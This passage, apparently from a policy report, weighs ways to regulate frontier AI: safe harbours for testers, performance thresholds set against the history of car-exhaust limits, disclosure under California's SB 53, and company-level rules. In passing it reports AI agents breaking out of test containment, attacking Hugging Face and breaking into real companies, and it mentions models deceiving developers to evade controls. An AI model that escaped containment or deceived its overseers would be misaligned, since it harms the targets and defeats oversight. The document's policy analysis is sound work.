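Independent researchers also look for dangers, but they may break a developer's terms of use when they try to make a model misbehave. The developer could then close their accounts or sue them. One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise people who test a model in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Casper and colleagues would require developers to state whether they have such a policy and what it covers. This would take developers little effort, but a developer could comply by stating that it had no such policy.

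Lawmakers could make the protection compulsory. The US Department of Justice set a partial precedent in 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, so researchers who test AI models would also need protection from civil claims.

Such protection would make a duty to identify risks more effective, because outsiders can reveal what a developer failed to look for. In the earlier example, if outsiders' work raised the chance of a court recognising neglect from 25 to 75 per cent, the average cost of not testing would rise from $1.5 million to $4.5 million, and the developer would save money by running the test itself.

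The protection should have limits. A researcher who finds that a model can take over a simulated water plant should be able to report it without fear of a lawsuit. If she tries the same attack on a real plant without permission, the plant's owner should be able to sue her even if she meant well. The same limit should apply to developers, since the harm to the victim is the same whether a university or the company that trained the model ran the attack.

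## Whether fixed performance levels help or distort safety research

Developers who must meet a performance threshold know which result someone will check. Critics expect this to pull safety researchers away from dangers the test leaves out, while supporters think a threshold would create demand for safety methods that nobody would otherwise pay for. Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws set a numerical performance level for frontier models, so both sides have little direct evidence of how safety teams would respond to one and rely mostly on examples from other industries.

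### Effort that follows the measure

The argument that fixed performance levels distort safety research is that if a law bars a developer from releasing a model until it reaches a required level on a named measure, the developer will move safety staff and money to that measure, because delay is expensive. Work on other dangers then shrinks, even if the researchers consider those dangers more serious.

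*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a short story to argue that fixed performance levels can distort safety research. A safety researcher wants more time to study her company's new model because some of its abilities worry her. But the model has become slightly worse at recognising faces, such as those of people with facial tattoos, and a fictional federal regulator will not approve it until she fixes this. Her manager agrees that the fault is trivial, but tells her to work on nothing else or lose her job. Everyone in the story knows the rules are out of date. In a second story, the regulator refuses a small laboratory the computing power for a harmless interpretability experiment, while defence contractors get theirs because the forms were written with them in mind.

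The essay calls its stories archetypes, so they are not evidence that this happens. The only real precedent it offers for the first story is the institutional review board, a committee that approves research on human subjects, and the essay gives no details.

Whether such a shift does harm depends on where the staff come from. Suppose a developer faces two dangers, each of which would cause 100 units of expected harm if nobody worked on it. With n researchers on a danger, the harm that remains is

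100 / (1 + n/25)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the first 25 researchers halve the danger, and later ones reduce it by less. A law then sets a performance level for one of the two dangers.

| Situation | Researchers on the measured danger | Researchers on the other danger | Total harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 50 | 50 | 67 |
| The developer moves 40 people | 90 | 10 | 93 |
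| The developer hires 40 people | 90 | 50 | 55 |

A regulator who looked only at the measured danger would see it fall from 33 to 22 in both of the last two rows, although total harm rose in one and fell in the other.

Moving researchers can also reduce total harm. If the measured danger were five times as large as the other, moving the 40 researchers would cut total harm from 200 to 180. And a developer that would have employed only 40 safety researchers without the law, 20 on each danger, would have left 111 units of harm, more than in any row of the table. The argument that the law does harm therefore depends on two further premises: that the developer's safety staff is roughly fixed, and that they would have divided their time sensibly without the law.

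The first premise is plausible only for the first year or two, because a developer can hire more people or move them from product work, as Anthropic did in 2026.

There is better evidence that a published measure attracts effort in AI. For example, scores on SWE-bench Pro, a faulty benchmark, rose rapidly. However, companies were competing to sell coding tools, and the scores do not show what happened to safety research. Nobody has shown that a test has drawn work away from a more important danger, and doing so would be difficult because outsiders rarely know what a safety team would otherwise have done.

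### Rules written around one technique

Critics also say that a fixed standard commits developers to today's methods, which is a strong objection to a rule that names a technique. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about 27 safety measures. One was "harmlessness training", which they described as using state-of-the-art techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains a model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers.

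If a law passed in 2022 had required reinforcement learning from human feedback by name, a developer that switched to direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, would have broken it, even if its models were just as safe. A developer could also have easily complied with the law without making its models much safer. Safety training did not stop Anthropic models from breaking into real companies during tests.

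A rule that sets only the required result avoids this problem, because the developer can change its training whenever it finds a better method. But the result has to be measured by some test, and a law that specifies the test freezes the method of evaluation. If a statute had specified SWE-bench Pro, for example, the test would have been out of date within months.

A fixed performance level can also favour one technique without explicitly requiring it. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) cites the observation that a performance standard may become a technology standard in practice if the regulator bases the required level on a prototype. The paper is about limits on car exhaust, the example that supporters of strict standards have most reason to use.

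### The limits on car exhaust

In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) define technology forcing as setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. A binding standard is meant to create a market for the missing technology and give everyone working on it the same target.

A binding level also protects a careful company from losing sales to less careful competitors. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million, and a developer that adds it alone loses another $200 million in sales to a rival. Each developer is better off without the safeguard, whatever the other does. If a law requires it, both pay $50 million and neither loses sales. OpenAI says it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, but nothing obliged its competitors to hold back a similar model.

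American carmakers faced much the same incentives in the 1960s. The president of the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote in 1970 that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market, as Ann Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. The case ended in a settlement, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

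The companies' statements about what was possible were also unreliable. A 1963 California law allowed the state to require exhaust controls once it had certified that practical and affordable ones existed. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes what followed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models.

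Congress went much further in the *Clean Air Amendments of 1970*. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than the rules for 1970 models allowed. From the 1976 model year, cars also had to emit at least 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides than the average measured in 1971 cars. The penalty was up to $10,000 for each car, so a company that sold 100,000 illegal cars risked $1 billion.

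Congress let the head of the EPA postpone each deadline by one year if a carmaker had tried in good faith to meet it and the technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences was to study whether the limits were feasible.

In 1972 five manufacturers asked for the extra year. The EPA had results from 500 test cars, but only one had met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and none had been driven the required 50,000 miles, according to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The agency refused because it predicted the technology would be ready. The court sent the decision back, and in April 1973 the agency granted the extra year.

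William Ruckelshaus, who then ran the EPA, used the delay to phase in catalytic converters. His decision, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), set temporary limits that he expected to require converters on every 1975 car sold in California, about a tenth of the American market. He set looser limits elsewhere because he feared that if carmakers fitted an unfamiliar device to all their cars at once, shortages and defects could stop production.

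Congress postponed the deadlines again in 1974. The EPA granted another year in 1975 because it feared that converters might emit dangerous sulphates, which turned out not to be a problem. Congress rewrote the schedule in 1977.

| Pollutant | Uncontrolled car (grams per mile) | Limit under the 1970 law | First deadline (model year) | Limit after the 1977 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 from 1980 |
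| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 from 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 from 1981 |

### What the limits achieved

Despite the delays, most cars sold in the United States in the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. General Motors fitted them to all its cars, Chrysler to 75 per cent and Ford to 70 per cent. These first converters reduced emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record put the improvement at 83 per cent of the final goal.

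Nitrogen oxides took longer to control. Carmakers first reduced them by adjusting the engine, which used more fuel and made cars worse to drive. A three-way converter can remove all three pollutants, but only if the mixture of air and fuel stays close to 14.5 to 1. Volvo, Saab, the catalyst maker Engelhard and the parts maker Bosch solved this by using an exhaust sensor to continually correct the mixture. In early 1975 a vice president of General Motors called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California announced that test Volvos had met all the original limits, even after allowing for 50,000 miles of wear, and used less fuel than Volvo's dirtier models. By 1978 General Motors planned to put three-way converters on all its 1981 cars.

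Dexter thinks that without foreign carmakers, perhaps nobody would have shown in time that the device was practical, and Congress might have weakened the limits further. Volvo and Saab were losing American sales because of rising costs, and saw advanced technology as a way to keep their customers. The strict limit gave them a reason to prove the larger companies wrong.

It is harder to say how much of this the deadlines caused. General Motors complained in 1972 that the law had in effect moved the government's goals for 1980 forward to 1975. The hydrocarbon limit finally took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, so Congress arguably ended up roughly where the government had already planned to be, with a weaker limit on nitrogen oxides. But cars with converters were on the road from 1975, and carmakers might well have missed a 1980 deadline too if they could have waited until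 1978 to take it seriously.

Patents provide some evidence that strictness mattered. In their 2011 article, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, Lee and his co-authors counted American patent applications for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade as the deadlines slipped, stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, and rose again around the time Congress tightened the limits in 1990. The researchers measured strictness by estimated compliance costs, which were significantly linked to patenting in 1970–73 and 1990–93. They report that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated.

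Lee and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the mid-1970s, that the industry had already worked out the three-way converter and needed fewer new ideas. A count of patents is also a poor guide to how useful each one was. But the pattern also appears outside the car industry. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) studied controls on sulphur dioxide from power stations and found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, did more to stimulate invention than public spending on research.

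None of this refutes the argument about misdirected effort. Lee and colleagues say they do not know whether the extra work on emissions displaced carmakers' other research. If carmakers did less work on crash safety as a result, for example, the patents would not show it. The car industry therefore provides good evidence that a binding level can produce new methods, but not about what companies gave up to produce them.

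The limits also steered research towards one kind of solution. Honda had an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, and Chrysler was developing one that burned a thin mixture of fuel and air very completely. Both had trouble meeting the stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which form at high combustion temperatures. Chrysler cut the number of 1976 cars it planned to build with its engine from 200,000 to 65,000, and some observers blamed the regulations. Steering research is harmful only when the limits leave out something important or include something that does not matter. Nitrogen oxides are a real pollutant, and limits that ignored them would have favoured engines that produced too much of them.

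### What would have to be true for AI

Exhaust limits worked partly because they measured the harmful emissions directly. Unless the manufacturer cheats, as Volkswagen later did, a car measured as emitting a gram less carbon monoxide puts a gram less into the air. A model's score on a test of biological knowledge is a much less direct measure of anyone's chance of making a weapon. A developer might meet a limit on dangerous biological help by making the model refuse nearly all questions about biology, including those from vaccine researchers. Like the early engine adjustments, which reduced one problem by making the car worse, this would make the model less useful. Developers might also have less reason to look for a better solution if the law gave no credit for useful answers.

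Some AI measures are more closely tied to harm than others. A model's internet access during testing, for example, directly affects the harm it could do, and an inspector can check it. A fixed containment requirement would therefore be less likely than a limit on a benchmark score to lead researchers to work on the wrong problem.

The rule must also be open to revision, but the history of the Clean Air Act shows that revision can be abused. Every change to the hydrocarbon deadline in the 1970s delayed it, and companies that expect a delay have less reason to invest in meeting the original date. A law on AI should make it easy to replace a bad test but much harder to allow more risk. A regulator cannot always separate these changes, because a new test may be easier to pass than the old one. It could run both tests on the same models for a few months and choose a pass mark on the new test that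 is at least as strict.

The level must also be within reach of known methods, or only slightly beyond them. Catalytic converters were already a known idea in 1970, and the carmakers' own researchers had concluded in 1957 that catalysts were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust. AI developers similarly know how to cut a test computer off from the internet, though they have sometimes failed to do it properly. But nobody knows how to make a model's refusals impossible to get around. A law that required this before release would in effect ban release until someone discovered how to do it or lawmakers gave way. Lawmakers may have a case for banning a very dangerous model, but they should base it on the danger and not promise that research will soon make the ban unnecessary.

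Given what the carmakers said in 1964, lawmakers cannot rely on developers alone to tell them what is achievable. The EPA dealt with this by holding public hearings, demanding test results from manufacturers and suppliers, and publishing its reasoning. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, treats these hearings as a way for regulators to create knowledge for themselves and the industry. An AI regulator with similar powers could learn a great deal from companies' unpublished safety tests.

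California's 1963 law suggests another method, in which a duty to use a new safeguard could begin a year after the regulator certifies that someone has shown it to work at a reasonable cost. No developer would have to meet an impossible requirement, and outside inventors would know that a successful safeguard would have customers. The weakness is that the duty never begins if nobody develops the safeguard.

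AI may also have fewer independent inventors. Engelhard could develop a converter and test it on an ordinary car, and because it profited from strict limits, it had a reason to contradict the carmakers who were its customers. Engelhard said Chrysler dropped it as a supplier for contradicting them, which Chrysler denied. An outside firm can build a filter for a chatbot's answers, but it generally needs the developer's permission to study or change the internals of a leading commercial model. A strict performance level would therefore do more for research if the law also gave outsiders access.

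### What experts agree on

A regulator that wanted to set a fixed performance level would also need some agreement about what reduces risk. The survey by Uuk and his co-authors is useful, although it is two years old. They drew their list of measures from published research and tested an earlier version on 15 people at a workshop. They then invited 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Of these, 76 completed the survey.

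Each expert rated how strongly they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce each of four systemic risks, and chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91 per cent |
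| Risk assessment before release | 70–86 per cent |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87 per cent |
| Thresholds set by a third party, with an immediate halt if a model crosses one | 51–78 per cent |

The last row is the closest to a fixed performance level. A majority of the experts supported it for every risk, and 97 per cent thought it technically feasible. This is evidence against the view that AI safety researchers disagree too much for any threshold to be worth having.

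But the survey did not ask the experts where to put the threshold. All 76 could have favoured a limit on help with cyberattacks while disagreeing about what it should be. Uuk and colleagues list the definition of intolerable thresholds as a subject for future research. They also asked the experts to imagine that the law required every measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. This assumes away most of the misdirected-effort argument, since a capable regulator would presumably not delay a release over a minor issue such as facial tattoos.

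The sample may favour regulation too. Only 6 of the 76 experts worked in industry, although about 52 of those invited did. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on AI. The experts rated effectiveness without considering cost, and the paper warns that those who agreed a measure would work did not necessarily want it adopted.

The experts had more doubts about some specific techniques. Only eight per cent thought "unlearning", which tries to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model, was not yet feasible, but it scored relatively low on effectiveness, and some experts wrote that people might be able to recover what had been removed. The paper recommends eight measures as priorities, and only one, the filtering of users' requests and models' answers, is a technical safeguard. The others concern how companies govern themselves, who examines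 their models, who hears about problems, and when development has to stop.

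## Alternatives that leave the method to the developer

If lawmakers do not know which technique or test score would make a model safe, they can leave those choices to developers and supervise how developers make them. Without specifying a passing score, a law can require a broad outcome, make developers publish and follow their own safety plans, or regulate the whole company instead of each model. The proposals differ mainly in who decides which risks a developer should have foreseen and how much safety is enough.

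### Principles first, rules later

In 2024 Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments begin with principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier models to an acceptable level. Each developer would choose how to comply. A regulator would supervise developers closely and could demand information and correct practices it found inadequate. Before each release, it might ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It might also keep staff permanently in developers' offices. Independent organisations would also test the models and check whether developers had followed their own policies.

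Meanwhile, the government would hire enough experts to make these judgements itself, and would write more specific rules as good practice emerged. This regime would apply only to frontier developers, since most AI systems pose smaller and better understood risks.

American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, from specific rules to principles. The early rules for power stations did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and regulators moved towards principles from the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies. This is a good reason to begin AI regulation with principles, but only for as long as the companies know more.

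Under the proposal, the developer has to say what level of risk is acceptable and the regulator has to decide whether it agrees, so both still face the problems of foreseeability and thresholds. The regulator can at least look at current evidence about a particular model, which a parliament cannot do years in advance. But a developer may not know where the limit is until it has nearly finished the model, and by then the regulator will be under pressure to approve a popular product.

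### Seven assumptions, two years on

Schuett and colleagues based their advice on seven assumptions, and accepted that more detailed rules might be better if some of those assumptions were wrong. Events since then support some of the assumptions more than others.

| Assumption | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Partly true. Nobody seems to have predicted how agents would attack Hugging Face, but every developer now knows that a model under test may break out. |
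| Many safety practices are immature | True of tests of ability, whose scores can depend heavily on the harness. No longer true of containment, where the basic precautions are well known. |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | True of work that needs full access to a leading model, but doubtful elsewhere. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Well supported. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. |
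| Regulators lack expertise and information | Truer of some governments than others, and partly their own choice. |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Hardly tested. The European Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, and SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a developer's plan. |
| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Probably true of the companies, though their customers may wait longer for new models. |

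The assumption about invention is strongest where the work depends on knowing a particular model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with features that OpenAI had designed, and an outside tester might not have found that set-up. But outsiders have made useful contributions. Researchers at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimisation, using models much smaller than the companies' best. METR investigated the July attack and reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about what OpenAI's agents were trying to do.

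A company that is best placed to invent new precautions is not necessarily best placed to decide whether to take existing ones. It may employ good safety researchers and still make their work difficult. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that in October 2026 three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and that they posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". This is only the researchers' side, and they may have meant the company's rules rather than the law. The incidents in Anthropic's tests are better evidence, because preventing them required no invention, only a check of whether a computer was connected to the internet.

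Whether regulators know too little to write rules depends on the regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and the EU's AI Office has commissioned its own biological tests and demanded information from more than 30 developers. In the US, by contrast, the Trump administration cancelled earlier requirements for developers to share safety test results with the federal government, according to KSL. A government that turns down information can't fairly cite its lack of knowledge as a reason not to write rules.

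Regulators also have to compete with the companies for staff. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines how California should carry out SB 53. Since working on it, one of the 13 authors has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under the law, and another has joined Anthropic. A government that wants to replace principles with good rules in a few years needs to hire more of these people than the companies do.

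Schuett and colleagues were unsure whether developers' poor incentives made specific rules preferable to principles. A company might interpret a principle in its own favour, but it might also look for loopholes in a specific rule. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that a voluntary safety pact the companies had signed with President Trump was "no substitute for hard law". He added that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". That speed makes it risky to trust the companies, but also hard to write a detailed rule that will still be useful next year.

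### Deciding how specific to be

To choose between principles and rules, Schuett and colleagues ask two sets of questions about each requirement. The first set puts an upper limit on how specific the requirement should be. It covers how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. The second set determines whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. It covers who has the expertise, how often the details will change, whose incentives are best, and whether higher bodies can supervise lower ones.

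They apply this to nine safety practices, including testing models for dangerous abilities. In 2024 they found no established best practice for such tests, particularly for elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or extra training to bring out a model's full ability. A detailed rule could therefore have gone out of date quickly. They also thought no outside body could specify the methods well, because each company knew best which techniques worked on its own models.

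They proposed keeping the requirement general in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A law might say only that developers must use adequate methods to test their systems. A slightly more detailed version would name the kinds of capability to test for, involve independent testers, and have developers consider the results when deciding whether to release a system.

The same questions give a more divided answer at the end of 2026, because some parts of testing have become much clearer than others.

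| Part of the practice | Is it clear what a developer should do? | Suitable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Containing the test | Yes, for the basics | A rule: no internet access by default, a check of the connection before each test, and live monitoring |
| Eliciting the model's full ability | No, because good methods differ between models and change within months | A principle: make a serious attempt, and justify the methods to the regulator |
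| Reporting the test | Mostly | A rule listing what to report, such as the harness, the baseline and the number of attempts |

A regulator would be best placed to write the rule on containment, because the precautions are simple enough for it to understand and it could update them faster than a legislature could. After July, Anthropic asked outside testers to commit to a similar list, so the companies can hardly claim that such a rule is too detailed to follow.

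The framework returns to thresholds for some other practices. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies should not tell developers how to prevent misuse, but could specify objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaking. Such an objective is a performance threshold, with the same difficulties of measuring rare failures and determined attackers. A standards body would set it instead of the legislature, and they warn elsewhere that industry may dominate standards bodies.

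They wanted specific rules for reporting from the start. The information a government needs is fairly clear, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

### Disclosure under SB 53

California's SB 53 relies mostly on reporting. It follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and requires them to disclose enough for others to check them.

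Large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites. The framework must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines by cause and scale, and how they handle cybersecurity and internal governance. They must review it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and its results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. A system card, the report that developers often publish with a new model, can satisfy this duty. Developers send their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models to the Office of Emergency Services.

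Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. According to the software vendor ObjectSecurity, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

Disclosure rules can be as vague as any principle. In comments on the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, Brundage and Ball noted that its request for information about training data could produce a few paragraphs or hundreds of pages. They recommended that drafters of such rules first decide how the government or the public would use the information.

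They also worried about developers hiding too much. SB 53 lets companies redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These reasons are legitimate, since a full account of how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous, but companies could also use them to hide almost anything embarrassing. Brundage and Ball proposed that the EU's AI Office publish how often it allows redactions and why. California could easily do the same.

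Under a disclosure law such as SB 53, the developer decides how safe a model must be, so the law needs no performance threshold. The developer also decides how to search for catastrophic risks, and therefore largely decides which ones it will foresee. Other people can read the developer's framework and object to it, but SB 53 gives them little power to change it.

### The first year

In October 2026 *Regulating the Frontier*, from the conservative think tank AEI, compared the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It concluded that compulsory transparency was the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In November Singer and colleagues similarly called SB 53 a critical first step but not the last one. They thought it could ease the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long because disclosure produces evidence in the meantime,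 as Casper and colleagues had also argued.

These judgements mostly concern the law's design. Singer also helped write the 2025 report that proposed the approach, so he was partly assessing his own idea. The law had been in force for only ten months, and the state need not publish its first annual summary of incident and whistleblower reports until 2027, so nobody outside the government can yet use official figures to say how much the law has revealed.

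Other states have shown interest in this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, and lists a bill in Michigan as well as the laws in New York and Illinois. This is evidence that legislators find the approach acceptable, but it doesn't show whether the approach makes models safer.

Singer and colleagues also list basic questions California still has to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They want the state to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

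The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the rules on incidents need work. SB 53, as passed, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it unless it fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Much of what the public knows about that summer's incidents came from Hugging Face, the companies' own posts and METR.

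### Weak plans, faithfully followed

The main objection to this kind of law is that a developer can protect itself by promising very little. Suppose one company commits in its framework to delay a model if more than 1 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeed, while a competitor commits only to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both find a success rate of 5 per cent and release their models without delay. The first company has broken its framework and risks a penalty, while the second has probably kept to its own, although its model is no safer. This gives developers a reason to avoid precise commitments.

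The penalty would be a minor concern for either company. A developer just large enough to face the law's heaviest duties has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for one violation.

Even a strong plan does little if nobody checks whether the developer follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowing is a weaker check than it looks because late amendments narrowed who is protected, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The state passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but they do not require developers to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation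 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

Supporters reply that a law requiring more would have to define good practice, and nobody agreed on that in 2025. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment and gives lawmakers the information to write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* adds that much of SB 53 writes into law what the major companies already claim to do. Although that part of the law requires little new of these companies, it stops them from quietly dropping a published promise when a competitor gets ahead. Publication also lets outsiders compare plans. In the example above, a journalist or a large customer could ask the second company why it had no figure.

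Disclosure exposes a bad plan, which may be enough to make a company that cares about its reputation improve it. It does not work on a company that would rather look vague than delay a product. A company can also change its plan before its next model, and a law that holds a developer to its own plan cannot enforce what the plan leaves out. Anthropic's policy, for example, no longer has a cyber category.

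So far, events fit the claim that disclosure prepares the way for better rules. Less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, his experts recommended that the state set baseline standards itself. They also want developers to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and they want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Schuett and colleagues expected this move from general duties to specific ones, but it came after a summer of break-ins, and California might have reached the same point without SB 53. The recommendations would need new laws or regulations to take effect.

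Lawmakers could reduce the problem of weak plans without choosing the safety level themselves. They could require every framework to state, for each catastrophic risk, the measurable result at which the developer would delay or withdraw a model. Each developer would still choose its own threshold, but one far looser than other developers' would be hard to defend.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They compare this with American banking, where many rules depend on the size of the institution because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures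 can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A medicine, by contrast, does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each medicine separately.

Their case against compute thresholds begins with OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024 that did better partly because it spent more time reasoning before it answered. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly used too little training computation to fall under SB 1047. Training computation is also hard to count. For example, a developer might train a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations on data that another model used 0.4 × 10^26 operations to generate. The total would exceed a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counted the operations used to generate the data. Lawmakers would have to settle many such questions, and developers would arrange their training around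 the answers.

A law could instead apply to any model that showed a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this for now because developers would have a reason not to investigate their models, since a discovery could bring new duties. A spending threshold avoids this problem because a company that spends $1 billion cannot escape regulation by failing to look for risks.

Regulating the company also covers dangers that do not belong to a single model:

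- a spy steals a valuable training method, or an employee sabotages the company's safety systems;
- the company quietly abolishes an internal committee that could have stopped a release;
- many small models, each below the threshold, work together on a task that none of them could do alone;
- the company uses a powerful model only for itself, for example to trade on financial markets.

The July attack partly resembled the last two, since it involved hundreds of agents and an internal research model. A law that covered everything a large developer did would clearly apply to unreleased models, whereas lawyers have to ask whether the AI Act does.

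A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and sooner if it was about to do something that might create them. The law would then also not have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when companies constantly adjust and combine existing ones.

SB 53 already partly does this, because its heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue as well as on computation. But revenue is a worse measure than research spending. A start-up that spent $2 billion on a powerful model before selling anything would escape those duties, though it would meet the $1 billion spending test.

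A spending threshold determines which companies the law covers without the need to measure a model's ability, but it doesn't set those companies' duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open, with options that range from disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. If the law required companies to manage their risks, whoever writes the duties would still have to decide which risks the companies should have foreseen and how far they had to reduce them.

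Companies might try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because American courts and regulators have ways of treating related companies as one, and because so few companies train frontier models that an attempt would be obvious.

The greater drawback is that the law would not cover dangerous models from small companies. A laboratory that spent $20 million on a specialised biological model would be far below the threshold, even if the model could greatly help someone make a weapon. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047, and it is stronger here. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They would want heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if such systems became common, because strict controls on who may possess a model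 would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Their approach therefore suits risks that appear first, or only, at the companies with the most money. For an ability that soon becomes cheap to develop, such as help with some kinds of hacking, it would give governments early warning but only a short period of control.

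## Alternatives that rely on outside checks, liability or prior approval

A developer that writes its own safety plan also decides how demanding the plan is, unless someone outside the company has power over the developer. Lawmakers could give that power to private inspectors whom the developer must hire, to courts that make it pay for the harm it causes, or to an agency that must approve each release. All three exist in other industries, and some American states have begun to use parts of the private inspection approach for AI.

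### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments set the outcome that regulation must achieve and let private regulators compete to achieve it. These regulators, some commercial and some non-profit, would sell developers the necessary rules, tests and monitoring. The government would license and supervise them, and every developer would have to hire one.

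Clark and Hadfield applied the idea to commercial drones, whose AI models an attacker can fool with specially designed inputs. In an example with invented details, a government might allow one crash from such attacks per million flights. One private regulator could require its clients to train their models on thousands of sample attacks, while a competitor could install software that lands a drone when its camera images look suspicious. A delivery company would hire whichever regulator cost it less, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients crashed too often.

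The argument for this is mainly about money and talent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Private investors paid for much of the work on AI, but inventing ways to regulate it fell largely to the public sector. If people could earn a living by developing better methods of regulation, more would work on the problem. The government would not have to understand every method, as long as it could tell which ones worked.

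The scheme differs from self-regulation because a government sets the outcome, and from an ordinary performance-based rule because a specialist, which can lose its own licence, acts as an intermediary between the government and the developer.

### Audits in Illinois and California

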